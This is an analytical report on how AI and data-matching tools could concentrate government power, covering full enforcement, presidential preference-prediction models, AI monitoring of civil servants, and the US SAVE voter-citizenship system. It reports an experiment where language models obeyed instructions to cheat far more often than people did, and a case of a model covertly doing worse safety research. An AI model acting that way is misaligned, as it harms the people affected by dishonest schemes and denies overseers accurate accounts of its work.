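Rozenshtein asks what happens when software applies the law to everyone without mistakes. American law contains thousands of crimes and millions of regulations, and no government has ever had the staff to enforce them all. Officials therefore choose which cases to pursue, and can overlook a trivial breach or excuse somebody who had a good reason. The Supreme Court has treated decisions not to enforce as presumptively beyond judicial review because agencies must ration their resources. If AI removes the shortage, that reason no longer applies. A president could order software to find every visa overstay and generate a case against each person, and could argue that the constitutional duty to "take care" that the laws are executed permits or even requires this.

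He adds that punishment would become harsher than Congress intended. Suppose a law sets a $1,000 fine, 100,000 people break it each year and inspectors catch 2 percent of them. The government collects $2 million. If software catches everyone, the government collects $100 million, and an offender's expected fine rises from $20 to $1,000. Legislators who set the fine expecting officials to pursue only serious cases did not intend that result.

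Rozenshtein acknowledges that discretion also lets officials excuse people they like and pursue people they don't, and that the records of whom they excused are usually poor. He grants that software that treated identical violations identically could satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection better than human judgment does, and that if it were also more accurate, it might be more just. He also sees a possible political benefit, since people with influence have a reason to get a bad law changed when it is enforced against everyone.

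## Central control over an organisation's own staff

A president who wants to enforce a law against everybody still needs people to do the work. Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened. "Poor Ike—it won't be a bit like the Army," he said. Rozenshtein uses the remark to argue that the real limits on presidents have been practical.

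The head of a large organisation has limited control over its staff, partly because front-line staff know things that headquarters doesn't and often couldn't put them in a report. The head also has time to consider at most a few dozen questions properly. And staff can refuse an order, delay carrying it out or tell a newspaper about it. AI could weaken all of these obstacles, though so far there is more theory than evidence about how much.

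### When headquarters should own the café

In economics, a decision right is the authority to settle a given kind of question inside an organisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how AI changes who should hold these rights. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. They also draw on Herbert Simon's point that a human mind can process only so much information, even when all of it is available.

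The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds. A manager works harder if she expects to keep more of what her effort earns, so ownership affects how much effort everyone puts in.

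The model divides the proceeds using the Shapley value, which pays each of the three parties the average of what it adds when it joins the group, taken over every possible order of arrival. The managers can't team up without headquarters, so in the half of the orders where a manager arrives before headquarters, she adds only what she can produce alone. In a sixth of the orders she joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and in the remaining third she completes the group.

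The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together, so λ = 1.3 means 30 percent more. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the yield from extra effort that the manager could obtain without headquarters, using only her own café.

Let v be the yield from a little extra effort when the manager works with headquarters and they have only her café. If headquarters owns both cafés, they are worth λv to that partnership, but she has nothing to work with alone, so her incentive is λv/6. If she owns her café, it is v/6 + αv/2. (She also gets a share of what the full group produces, which is the same in both cases.) Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

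λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α

| Local autonomy (α) | Incentive if headquarters owns | Incentive if manager owns | λ must exceed | Does λ = 1.3 suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.217v | 0.267v | 1.60 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.217v | 0.192v | 1.15 | Yes |

A manager who could earn a fifth of the yield alone works harder as an owner, while one who could earn only a twentieth works harder if headquarters owns the café and coordinates it with the other. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to produce more in total, because headquarters also makes an effort and always has a stronger incentive to do so when it owns the cafés. Even at α = 0.2, central ownership may produce more if headquarters' extra effort is worth more than what the managers hold back.

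All this assumes that headquarters can run a café without knowing what its manager knows. Suppose instead that headquarters needs her knowledge and she can't pass it on. A second café is useless to headquarters unless its manager is there too, so λ drops out of the comparison. Headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the cafés, but each manager has an incentive that is stronger by αv/2 if she owns her café. Decentralised ownership is therefore better, however valuable coordination might have been. This is Hayek's conclusion, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI undermines it by turning local knowledge into data. Once headquarters can learn from sales records which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream, the first condition applies again.

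They treat limited attention in a similar way. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose a company has 100 cafés, with λ = 1.3 and α = 0.05. If headquarters can follow 40 of them, λ would have to exceed 2.6 for the condition to hold. Software that lets headquarters follow all 100 lowers that threshold to 1.05. With λ at 1.3, the condition holds once headquarters can follow 81 cafés.

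A change that increases the total surplus can still leave one side with none of it. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives the example of a wholesaler and a shopkeeper who split their revenue equally because each knows something the other needs. With the paper's figures scaled up for convenience, their joint surplus after the cost of their effort is $600, or $300 each. Then the wholesaler's software learns everything the shopkeeper knew about local demand. The wholesaler no longer has to bargain and pays the shopkeeper just enough to cover the cost of the work. The joint surplus rises to $800 and the wholesaler takes all of it, while the shopkeeper works twice as hard for the same revenue.

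Governments also have a reason to leave officials some discretion when the officials know more than the minister. If that is the only reason, software that passes their knowledge upwards removes it. The parallel with government isn't direct, though, because a tax inspector doesn't own the tax office, and a president may want control even where it makes the administration worse.

### Evidence from shops, and a reply

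Some firms centralised decisions long before modern AI. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central staff came to decide what each store would stock and how much of it.

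These cases are good evidence that information technology can move decision rights. The broader statistics are weaker evidence. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger. But a firm can grow without taking decisions away from its managers, and industries can become concentrated for reasons unrelated to software. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions.

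In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could instead weaken central control. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already codifies many local decisions. If AI can copy headquarters' skills, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment on developing new ideas in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. He also expects AI to spread quickly, since 40 percent of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024, and he sees no particular reason in the model why only headquarters would have it.

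Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb's reply is strongest for people who can leave. A café owner with good forecasting software can leave the franchise and continue to run the café, but a benefits caseworker with the same software can't set up a rival benefits office. She may understand her cases better, but her superiors still decide which ones she can settle.

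### Screening work against a president's preferences

Nearly three million people work for the American executive branch, and Rozenshtein estimates that even a diligent president can attend to only 20 or 30 major issues. Career officials decide the rest, sometimes without knowing what the president wants and sometimes against his wishes. Rozenshtein imagines the White House training a model, which he calls TrumpGPT, on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it can predict his opinion on almost anything. Officials would have to submit their memos and recommendations to it. The model would predict the president's position even on questions where he has never had a view, such as wetland permits or organic food labels. To keep it accurate, staff would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions and feed back his corrections.

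The sampling step may be the weakest part of the design. Suppose the model screens a million decisions a week and gets the president's wishes wrong in 1 percent of them, or 10,000. If the president reviews 50 decisions chosen at random, the sample has a 60 percent chance of containing no errors. Whoever maintains the model and picks the sample could therefore gain much of the control that the president appears to have.

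In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith put several other objections to Rozenshtein. For example, he asked how a model could have predicted whether Donald Trump wanted a second strike on a boat during operations near Venezuela in September 2025. Trump later said he would not have wanted it. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have approved it if the decision had been his, provided it caused no bad publicity. A close observer and the president himself gave different answers, so there may have been no settled preference for a model to learn.

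Goldsmith also worried about losing what officials learn by arguing with one another, including facts the president never knew. A sensible president might prefer to train separate models on trusted experts further down the hierarchy, so delegation would still have some value. He was very skeptical that the government could build any of this within three to five years.

Rozenshtein conceded that a government-wide system might take a long time, but said his argument needs only a model that represents the president better than the existing chain of subordinates does. He expects such a model to matter most in routine work such as asylum claims, and least in prominent decisions, which the president's own circle already watches. A model could score every asylum application, and the White House could make the scoring stricter or more lenient for the whole country at once. This narrower version seems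 plausible because the government would need only a scoring model and a threshold.

ProPublica's reporting supports Goldsmith's doubts about competence. After a presidential order in February 2025 required the Department of Veterans Affairs to review all its contracts within 30 days, the cost-cutting unit DOGE used an AI tool to help. ProPublica obtained the tool's code and prompts, and experts who examined them found serious flaws, including a reliance on older general-purpose models unsuited to the task. Sahil Lavingia, who worked on the tool, said he was sure that mistakes were made. Bad software does not necessarily limit central power, though, because a central team can still act on a poor analysis.

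There is also a democratic case for central control. Voters choose the president but not the civil service, so Goldsmith asked why it would be wrong for officials to follow the president's wishes more closely, provided the system obeyed the law. Rozenshtein answered that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it would. He also suggested that supporters imagine the system in the hands of a president they detest. He thought the independence and expert dissent that presidents complain about may protect the public from tyranny.

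### One adviser in the Oval Office

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) disagrees with Rozenshtein, arguing that the greater change will come from sending information up to a single system that advises the president. He imagines a central interface connected to several AI agents, perhaps one for each department, drawing on classified and unclassified data. Keeping the agents' data separate could stop one agent's invented facts from reaching the others, and would help investigators trace who or what produced a piece of advice.

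Such a system would address the problem of limited attention at the top without involving most of the staff. It would also face few legal limits, because most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives that a president does not have to follow. DiNapoli says the Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance of Americans, the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep prompts and answers, and the Constitution may not let a president hand over certain decisions to the system. He also warns that a flattering model could create an echo chamber at the highest level of government.

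Trump had reportedly already turned to a commercial chatbot for strategic advice when DiNapoli assumed that security risks would keep presidents from doing so. In FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026), the House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia cite reports that he spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, and asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Raskin and Garcia requested a briefing on what records the White House keeps of such conversations, which they argue the Presidential Records Act covers. The reports do not establish that Grok's answers changed any decision. If a president did come to rely on such a chatbot, the company that trains it would gain some influence, and officials who might have corrected a bad answer might never see it.

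### Refusals, delays and leaks

A well-informed leader still needs people to carry out orders, and people, unlike software built to obey, may refuse for several reasons. One is fear of later prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the law protects federal employees from punishment if they refuse to break it, and that officials have moral and political commitments of their own.

Leaks also depend on staff. The My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the NSA's mass surveillance all became public because insiders disclosed them. If AI systems that keep secrets by design can do the work of staff, O'Keefe and colleagues expect officials to give those systems the most controversial tasks. AI agents could also finish an unlawful operation before a court could stop it, or act online without revealing that they worked for the government.

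Staff refusal is an unreliable check on abuse. The IRS's chief counsel lost his post after refusing to hand over taxpayers' addresses, and Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years even though many people worked on it. Officials can also use delay to obstruct a lawful policy that people voted for. But a leader who needs thousands of people to carry out an abuse risks some of them refusing or disclosing it, and that risk falls when fewer people are needed.

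Staff cuts can reduce that number before the software is good enough to replace anyone. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called human oversight of AI "untenable" after the department lost staff.

### Whether machines refuse less than people do

The best experimental evidence on obedience comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), which reports 13 experiments on people who could earn money by cheating. In the basic task, a participant saw ten die rolls and reported them, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6.

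The first study, with 597 participants, tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. Some participants reported die rolls themselves. Others wrote a rule for each number, chose example reports for the machine to learn from, or turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, in which 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results.

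| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | about 75% |
| Chose examples for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% |

With the dial, participants could get dishonest reports without writing down a false number. An official who tells an AI system to reduce benefit spending, without saying how, could be in much the same position.

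The researchers then compared human and machine subordinates. They asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language and recruited 975 others to carry them out, with a bonus for following them. They also gave such instructions to four language models. A further experiment used a tax return instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as tax.

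Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Machines carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the dice task. Machines still complied with instructions written for people, and many people still refused instructions written for machines, so the wording does not explain the difference. Participants also did not ask machines to cheat much more often than they asked people to. The dice task showed no clear difference, and in the tax task participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of income on average, compared with 85 percent for human agents.

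Differences in compliance compound when a scheme needs several people or machines to cooperate. If it needs five people and each complies 40 percent of the time, it succeeds about 1 percent of the time. With five machines that each comply 95 percent of the time, it succeeds 77 percent of the time. These figures assume that each decides independently, which is doubtful for colleagues under the same boss and more doubtful for five copies of one model. Copies that share a disposition to refuse might all refuse, but if one complies, the others probably will too.

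Warnings helped, but after a general reminder about fairness and integrity, three of the four models still mostly cheated at dice. The most effective warning explicitly forbade misreporting and came at the end of the user's instructions. This gives little protection against a dishonest boss, who writes those instructions and can leave the warning out.

The stakes were a few cents, and the participants were members of the public recruited online. Real officials could refuse less often because refusing may end their careers, though complying may also expose them to prosecution. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are old, and the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones. The experiments still show that an AI system won't necessarily refuse where a person would.

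AI staff are not perfectly obedient either. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Such behaviour can frustrate an employer, but unlike an open refusal or a leak, it gives nobody outside the organisation a reason to investigate.

### Monitoring civil servants

An organisation that still depends on people can use AI to watch them, which sometimes benefits the public. Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* reports that a Chinese system helped catch 8,721 officials by comparing data on their work and personal lives, although officials resisted it and the government had restricted it to 30 counties and cities. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes a newer case in Zhejiang province,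 where investigators detained an administrator in January 2025 after AI flagged several public tenders. The state broadcaster said he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes. A local inspector said there were too many tenders for people to look at every one. Both accounts report successes, but neither gives figures for false accusations or shows whether the people who run these systems would let themselves be investigated.

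American federal employees have little legal protection from such monitoring. Rozenshtein notes that they have limited privacy rights in their work communications, so the Fourth Amendment permits most of it. Using OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model to read 50 short messages a day from each of three million employees would cost only about $600 a day.

The best-documented American case began in January 2025, when the administration sent federal workers an email titled "Fork in the Road", which offered deferred resignation to those who opposed its changes to the workforce. Wired's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers*, based on materials its reporters saw, found that DOGE staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, tested and used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify the replies. Rozenshtein observes that similar software could assess loyalty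 or dissent, but sorting resignations is not evidence that DOGE did so.

Less is certain about a later email that told employees to list what they had done in the past week. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers* cites three sources who expected a language model to read the answers and determine whether each person's job was necessary. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith he didn't know how far DOGE had got with this plan.

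The claim of political monitoring at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) remains an allegation. Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported in April 2025 that, according to two people, Trump appointees had told EPA managers that DOGE was using AI to look for hostility to Trump or Musk in staff communications, including on Microsoft Teams. A third source had heard something similar, but Reuters could not confirm that the software was in use. The EPA later said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. This did not directly address the allegation of surveillance. One manager reportedly warned staff to be careful what they said, typed and did, which could keep people quiet whether or not the software existed.

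DOGE's own messages were harder to examine. Another source told Reuters that DOGE staff used Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. In March 2025 a federal judge cited the unit's "unusual secrecy" in ordering it to start handing over records to a watchdog group. The group had received none by the time of the Reuters report.

In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had unlawfully given DOGE millions of employee records, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). A month earlier, another court paused a question asking job applicants how they would advance the president's agenda, as FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications* (2026) reports. Neither ruling concerned AI monitoring, but a screening model could use employee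 records and answers about loyalty.

Officials in the intelligence agencies may have successfully resisted central control. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, said in early 2025 that she had fired more than 100 officers over sexual and other personal discussions on an internal chat system. She then announced an investigation of the agencies' chat platforms to find leakers and unprofessional conversations, according to Government Executive (2025). The announcement did not mention AI.

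Marcus, in *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies*, relays a *Washington Post* report about the Director's Initiatives Group, a team Gabbard set up. The *Post* reported that the team sought emails and chat logs from the CIA, the NSA and other agencies so that AI tools could look for employees who opposed Trump's agenda. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that the attempt had so far failed, and that a combined archive would be a "treasure trove" for foreign spies. Gabbard's spokesperson disputed the report. The House Democrats Lofgren and Raskin wrote to the acting inspector general about it, but their letter relied on the *Post*'s account, so it does not independently confirm it.

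Congress then passed a law in December 2025 requiring Gabbard to report on the group's leadership, staffing and hiring. Her office missed the January deadline. In February she said she had reassigned the group's members, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force* (2026). Two sources blamed the reassignments on mistakes, including a false link between a federal security worker and the pipe bombs planted in Washington before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Her office denied any mistakes and said the group had always been temporary.

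## Voter rolls, state data and electoral competition

The next election is one of the strongest checks on a government that misuses its control over officials, because voters can remove it. Data can be used in ways that weaken this check even if the vote takes place on time and officials count every ballot correctly. Officials who rely on wrongly matched records may remove eligible people from the electoral roll. A governing party can also use state records to contact voters its rivals cannot reach.

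### How SAVE became a check on voters

The US government launched the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) in 1987 to help agencies check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it. Election officials could also use it, but they had to pay for searches, run them one at a time and supply each person's immigration number, which voter registration forms don't ask for. Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that has sued in Texas over the system's use, says in *What Is the SAVE System?* that fewer than a dozen states had agreements to check voters this way before 2025.

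On 25 March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data and to review voter rolls with DOGE. USCIS then linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, including those born in the country. States could now search by full or partial Social Security number and upload a whole voter roll at once. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained a recording of a video call in which a USCIS official told activists that his team had tested and deployed the new tool in two weeks.

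SAVE is mainly a data-matching system, not advanced AI. Its added reach comes from the Social Security file and the bulk upload.

The data-sharing agreement of 15 May 2025 allows Social Security data to be used to check voters, so records that people supplied for their pensions can affect their right to vote. ProPublica found that the agreement also allows other authorised inquiries into people's citizenship or immigration status and does not rule out immigration enforcement. SAVE keeps the voter data that states upload, along with the result of each search, so voter records may help immigration officers. Brian Broderick, who heads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, has said that the agency refers voters flagged as noncitizens to DHS for possible criminal investigation.

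### How the system checks a voter

A hypothetical Texas voter moved from Argentina, got a Social Security number for her first job and became a citizen ten years later. The state uploads her name, date of birth and Social Security number to SAVE, which first checks her citizenship in the Social Security file. That file still lists her as a noncitizen because nobody has updated it.

That result prompts SAVE to search other federal records. But as of December 2025, SAVE could search DHS's own files only with an immigration number, which Social Security often doesn't have. If SAVE finds nothing newer, it returns her name to the state as a potential noncitizen. A USCIS employee told Missouri officials that the files SAVE could not search held some of the most accurate citizenship information available.

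DHS added passport data to SAVE in late 2025, which helps if the voter has a passport. USCIS acknowledges that SAVE still can't verify some categories of foreign-born citizens. Searches by partial Social Security number also make false matches more likely.

By late August 2025, SAVE had identified 96.3 percent of the voters it checked as citizens, 0.5 percent as dead and 0.04 percent as noncitizens. It could not find the other 3.1 percent or needed more information about them. This unresolved group was nearly 80 times as large as the group flagged as noncitizens.

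A year later, the government told the Supreme Court that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, about one in 2,270. If the unresolved share stayed the same, SAVE also could not determine the citizenship of about two million people. The state agreements that ProPublica reviewed require officials to investigate such cases further and, if SAVE still can't confirm citizenship, to ask the voter for proof.

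### How many flags were wrong

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE on 7 December 2026. Stella (2026), in *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens*, reports that SAVE had flagged 0.018 percent of the voters in the study as possible noncitizens, and that 22 percent of those flagged were citizens. The think tank thought the true share was probably higher.

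State and county figures vary widely.

| Place | Voters flagged | Later cleared | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 | 578 | 21% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |

Texas checked its whole roll of 18 million voters. Missouri checked only about 6,000 people whom it already had reason to doubt, so its figures don't show what checking a full roll would find.

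The 578 Texans were about one in 31,000 of the voters checked. That is a very low error rate, but so few noncitizens are on the rolls that at least a fifth of the flags were still wrong. Fraud models have the same base-rate problem.

The Texas Secretary of State attributed 506 of the 578 corrections to passport information that DHS added after the state's first search, according to an announcement quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). If Texas had waited for that data, it could have avoided about seven-eighths of the errors it has found. But a review that relies on passport data is less likely to clear citizens without passports.

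In Denton County, 12 of the 84 flagged voters proved they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they weren't citizens, and election staff had registered them anyway. Nobody had established the status of the other 58, so the share of wrong flags could have been anywhere from 14 to 83 percent. Frank Phillips, the county's elections administrator, suspected that many of those flagged were citizens, but he removed people who missed the deadline to reply.

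### What states did with the names

SAVE doesn't remove anyone from a voter roll. Broderick defended it by saying that states must decide what to do when SAVE can't confirm someone's citizenship. But a spokesperson for the Texas Secretary of State said her office had not reviewed the results before sending them to counties, because it is not an investigative agency. Many county clerks then complained that they had received little guidance. Each level of government could say that another was responsible for checking the results.

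The state sometimes already held better evidence of citizenship. The Texas Department of Public Safety requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a driver's licence. The Secretary of State's office did not at first check the department's records or tell counties to check them. Travis County later learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already given the department proof.

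Missouri told counties to stop voters flagged by SAVE from voting while it checked the results. In Boone County, clerk Brianna Lennon found that her staff had helped the second person on her list register at his naturalisation ceremony. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House to object. The election board in St. Louis refused to change anyone's status after its lawyer advised against it. In January 2026 the state sent shorter lists and told counties to restore the people SAVE had wrongly flagged.

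These refusals protected people who might not have known that anything was wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some states gave voters only a month to prove their eligibility, while others suspended them immediately. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised, lost his Texas registration because he did not answer a letter in time. Joffe-Block (2026), in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*, reports that Nel renewed his passport, took it to county officials and got back on the roll. He was in time to vote in the spring primary and runoff, but someone who learns of the problem on election day may be too late to fix it.

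### The case for checking citizenship this way

States generally accept a new voter's sworn statement of citizenship, and election officials had wanted better federal data for years. The alternatives could be worse, as in 2019, when Texas abandoned a search based on its own records after it wrongly flagged thousands of citizens as possible noncitizens. SAVE can confirm most people's citizenship without asking them for anything. The Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) argues that accurate data could remove the need for the physical document checks that Republicans in Congress have proposed.

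The system has also found people who should not have been on the rolls. PolitiFact reports that Polk County, Florida, which has about 444,900 registered voters, removed 69 people after confirming they were noncitizens. Alachua County removed nine, three of whom had voted in the previous four years. Polk could not say how many flagged voters turned out to be citizens.

None of this supports the claim that noncitizens vote in large numbers. In July 2026 DHS announced that it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia, which has 8.1 million registered voters. Groves (2026) reports in *Most 'noncitizen voters' DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most were applicants whose registrations the state was already holding back while it investigated their citizenship. Only about 150 of those flagged had ever voted, and their citizenship status was unconfirmed. Georgia's Secretary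 of State, Brad Raffensperger, nevertheless wanted states to regain access to SAVE to keep their rolls accurate.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's position seems right. It found that SAVE performs poorly as the only test of citizenship but is useful as a first screen, according to Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*. A state can use SAVE to confirm most voters and investigate the few it flags before asking them for documents. In the long term, the think tank would prefer Congress to adapt a Social Security system that already verifies new voters' details. A system with clear legal authority would depend less on who is president.

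### The litigation

The League of Women Voters, three of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued over the overhaul in 2025. DHS and the Social Security Administration published the required privacy notices only after the lawsuit, when the changes were already in use. Tens of thousands of people sent critical comments, but the agencies kept their plans.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the agencies had no statutory authority for the overhaul. She found that they had violated the Social Security Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the Privacy Act, which governs federal records about individuals. She wrote that the agencies had "haphazardly combined and repurposed" Americans' private information, including citizenship data they knew to be unreliable. Her order stopped them from using the expanded system.

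The government had argued that a 1996 immigration law explicitly allows agencies to share information to verify citizenship. It also saw no reason to assume that states wanted to remove large numbers of citizens carelessly. This is a fair point about motive, but Missouri's suspensions show that states could make serious mistakes without wanting to do that.

On 4 September the federal appeals court in Washington refused by two votes to one to pause Sooknanan's ruling. The majority pointed to two naturalised citizens whose Social Security records still listed them as noncitizens, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters*.

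The government went to the Supreme Court, arguing that the order made ineligible voters harder to detect and damaged public confidence in elections. The challengers replied that Congress had never authorised a "master database of U.S. Citizens" and that the government had not released the system's error rate.

The Supreme Court sided with the government on 25 September and let officials use the system while the appeal continues. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election but allows inquiries into individuals. In its unsigned opinion, the majority objected that Sooknanan's order prevented the government from using SAVE for those inquiries. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that Jackson criticised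 the majority for leaving out the harm the system might do, such as cancelling the registrations of recently naturalised citizens.

The order did not settle whether the overhaul was lawful. Sooknanan's ruling had stopped the system for about three months, but by then states had run the records of more than 60 million voters through it.

### The November midterms

The 90-day rule probably limited the immediate effect of the Supreme Court's order more than any feature of the software did. Votebeat's *Why the Supreme Court's latest pro-Trump ruling is unlikely to affect...* (2026) predicted no widespread removals before the vote. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported five weeks before election day that the wider search for noncitizens had not produced purges large enough to meaningfully affect the midterms. Richer (2026), in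 *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, expected the order to change little about how officials run elections and thought it might slightly improve the rolls.

Before the election, the administration also tried to get states to throw out thousands of ballots. Stella reports that it largely failed and that courts rejected its attacks on how states run elections.

A rough calculation shows why the number of people flagged matters so much. The votes that a party loses from its lead when officials wrongly remove people are:

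eligible people removed × share who would have voted × (share for that party − share for its opponent)

Removing all 2,724 flagged Texans from the rolls would reduce one party's margin by about 490 votes if all of them were citizens (contrary to the evidence), 60 percent would have voted, and those voters favoured that party by 65 to 35. A change of that size could decide a local race but would rarely decide a statewide one.

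If the state also removed everyone whose citizenship SAVE could not determine, it would remove another 558,000 Texans at the 3.1 percent rate from August 2025. If all of them were eligible, the party would lose about 100,000 votes under the same assumptions about turnout and party support. No state is known to have done this. But a change in how officials treat inconclusive searches could affect far more people than the flags do, without any improvement in the software.

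States may resume large searches and removals now that the midterms are over. A separate executive order of March 2026 could also make the federal data more important, because it tells agencies to use SAVE and other records to compile lists of citizens in each state. The National Constitution Center (2026) reports that the order also requires the Postal Service to deliver mail ballots only to people on a federal list. The Supreme Court let the order proceed in August while legal challenges continued, but said its decision did not mean that every step taken under the order would be lawful. If the government carries out the plan, an eligible voter who is on the state's roll but missing from the federal list could be denied a mail ballot.

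### India's roll revision

In June 2025 India's Election Commission began a much more demanding procedure, called a Special Intensive Revision, in Bihar, a state with about 79 million registered voters. People had to submit new forms, and many also had to supply documents. The draft roll omitted about 6.5 million names. The Commission said most of these people had died, moved or registered twice. The Supreme Court ordered it to publish the missing names with reasons. The final roll had about 74 million voters.

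When the Commission extended the revision to West Bengal, it used software to link voters to the 2002 electoral roll. The software flagged "logical discrepancies", such as a father's name that differed between records or a parent less than 15 years older than a child. Rules like these can find false family links, but they also flag people whose names officials spelled differently when converting them from Bengali to English. Like SAVE, the software mostly compared records and did not need advanced AI.

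About 12.5 million people in West Bengal faced questions because of these discrepancies or because officials could not link them to the old roll. Around 6 million cases were still unresolved when the Commission published its final roll in February 2026. Judicial officers decided those cases before the state election in April, restoring roughly 3.3 million people and excluding about 2.7 million.

More than half of the people in those disputed cases therefore kept their right to vote. The exclusions averaged about 9,200 per constituency across the state's 294 constituencies, more than the winning margin in many close races. That justifies a careful investigation but does not show that the revision changed who won. Some of those excluded were presumably ineligible, others would not have voted, and the rest may not have supported the same party.

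### State data in Hungarian campaigns

A government can use personal data to gain an electoral advantage without removing anyone from the voter roll. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that Hungary's government had used personal data collected for public services to spread the messages of the ruling party, Fidesz. People who had given their contact details when registering for a COVID-19 vaccine later received political messages. The organisation also found that the authorities had reused data from applications for tax benefits and from a professional body with compulsory membership.

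Voters had little choice about giving the government this information, since they wanted a vaccine or needed to comply with the law. An opposition party would have to collect its contacts one by one, while the government already had a list and could update it whenever people used a public service. Purpose limitation, the principle that restricts reusing personal data for purposes other than the one it was collected for, is supposed to prevent this. AI could increase the government's advantage by writing a different message for each recipient, but the Hungarian practice required little more than a mailing list.

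Fidesz won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2022, but Human Rights Watch did not establish how many votes the messages gained. The party also benefited from friendly media, state advertising and favourable electoral rules, so its victory is weak evidence that the data affected the result.

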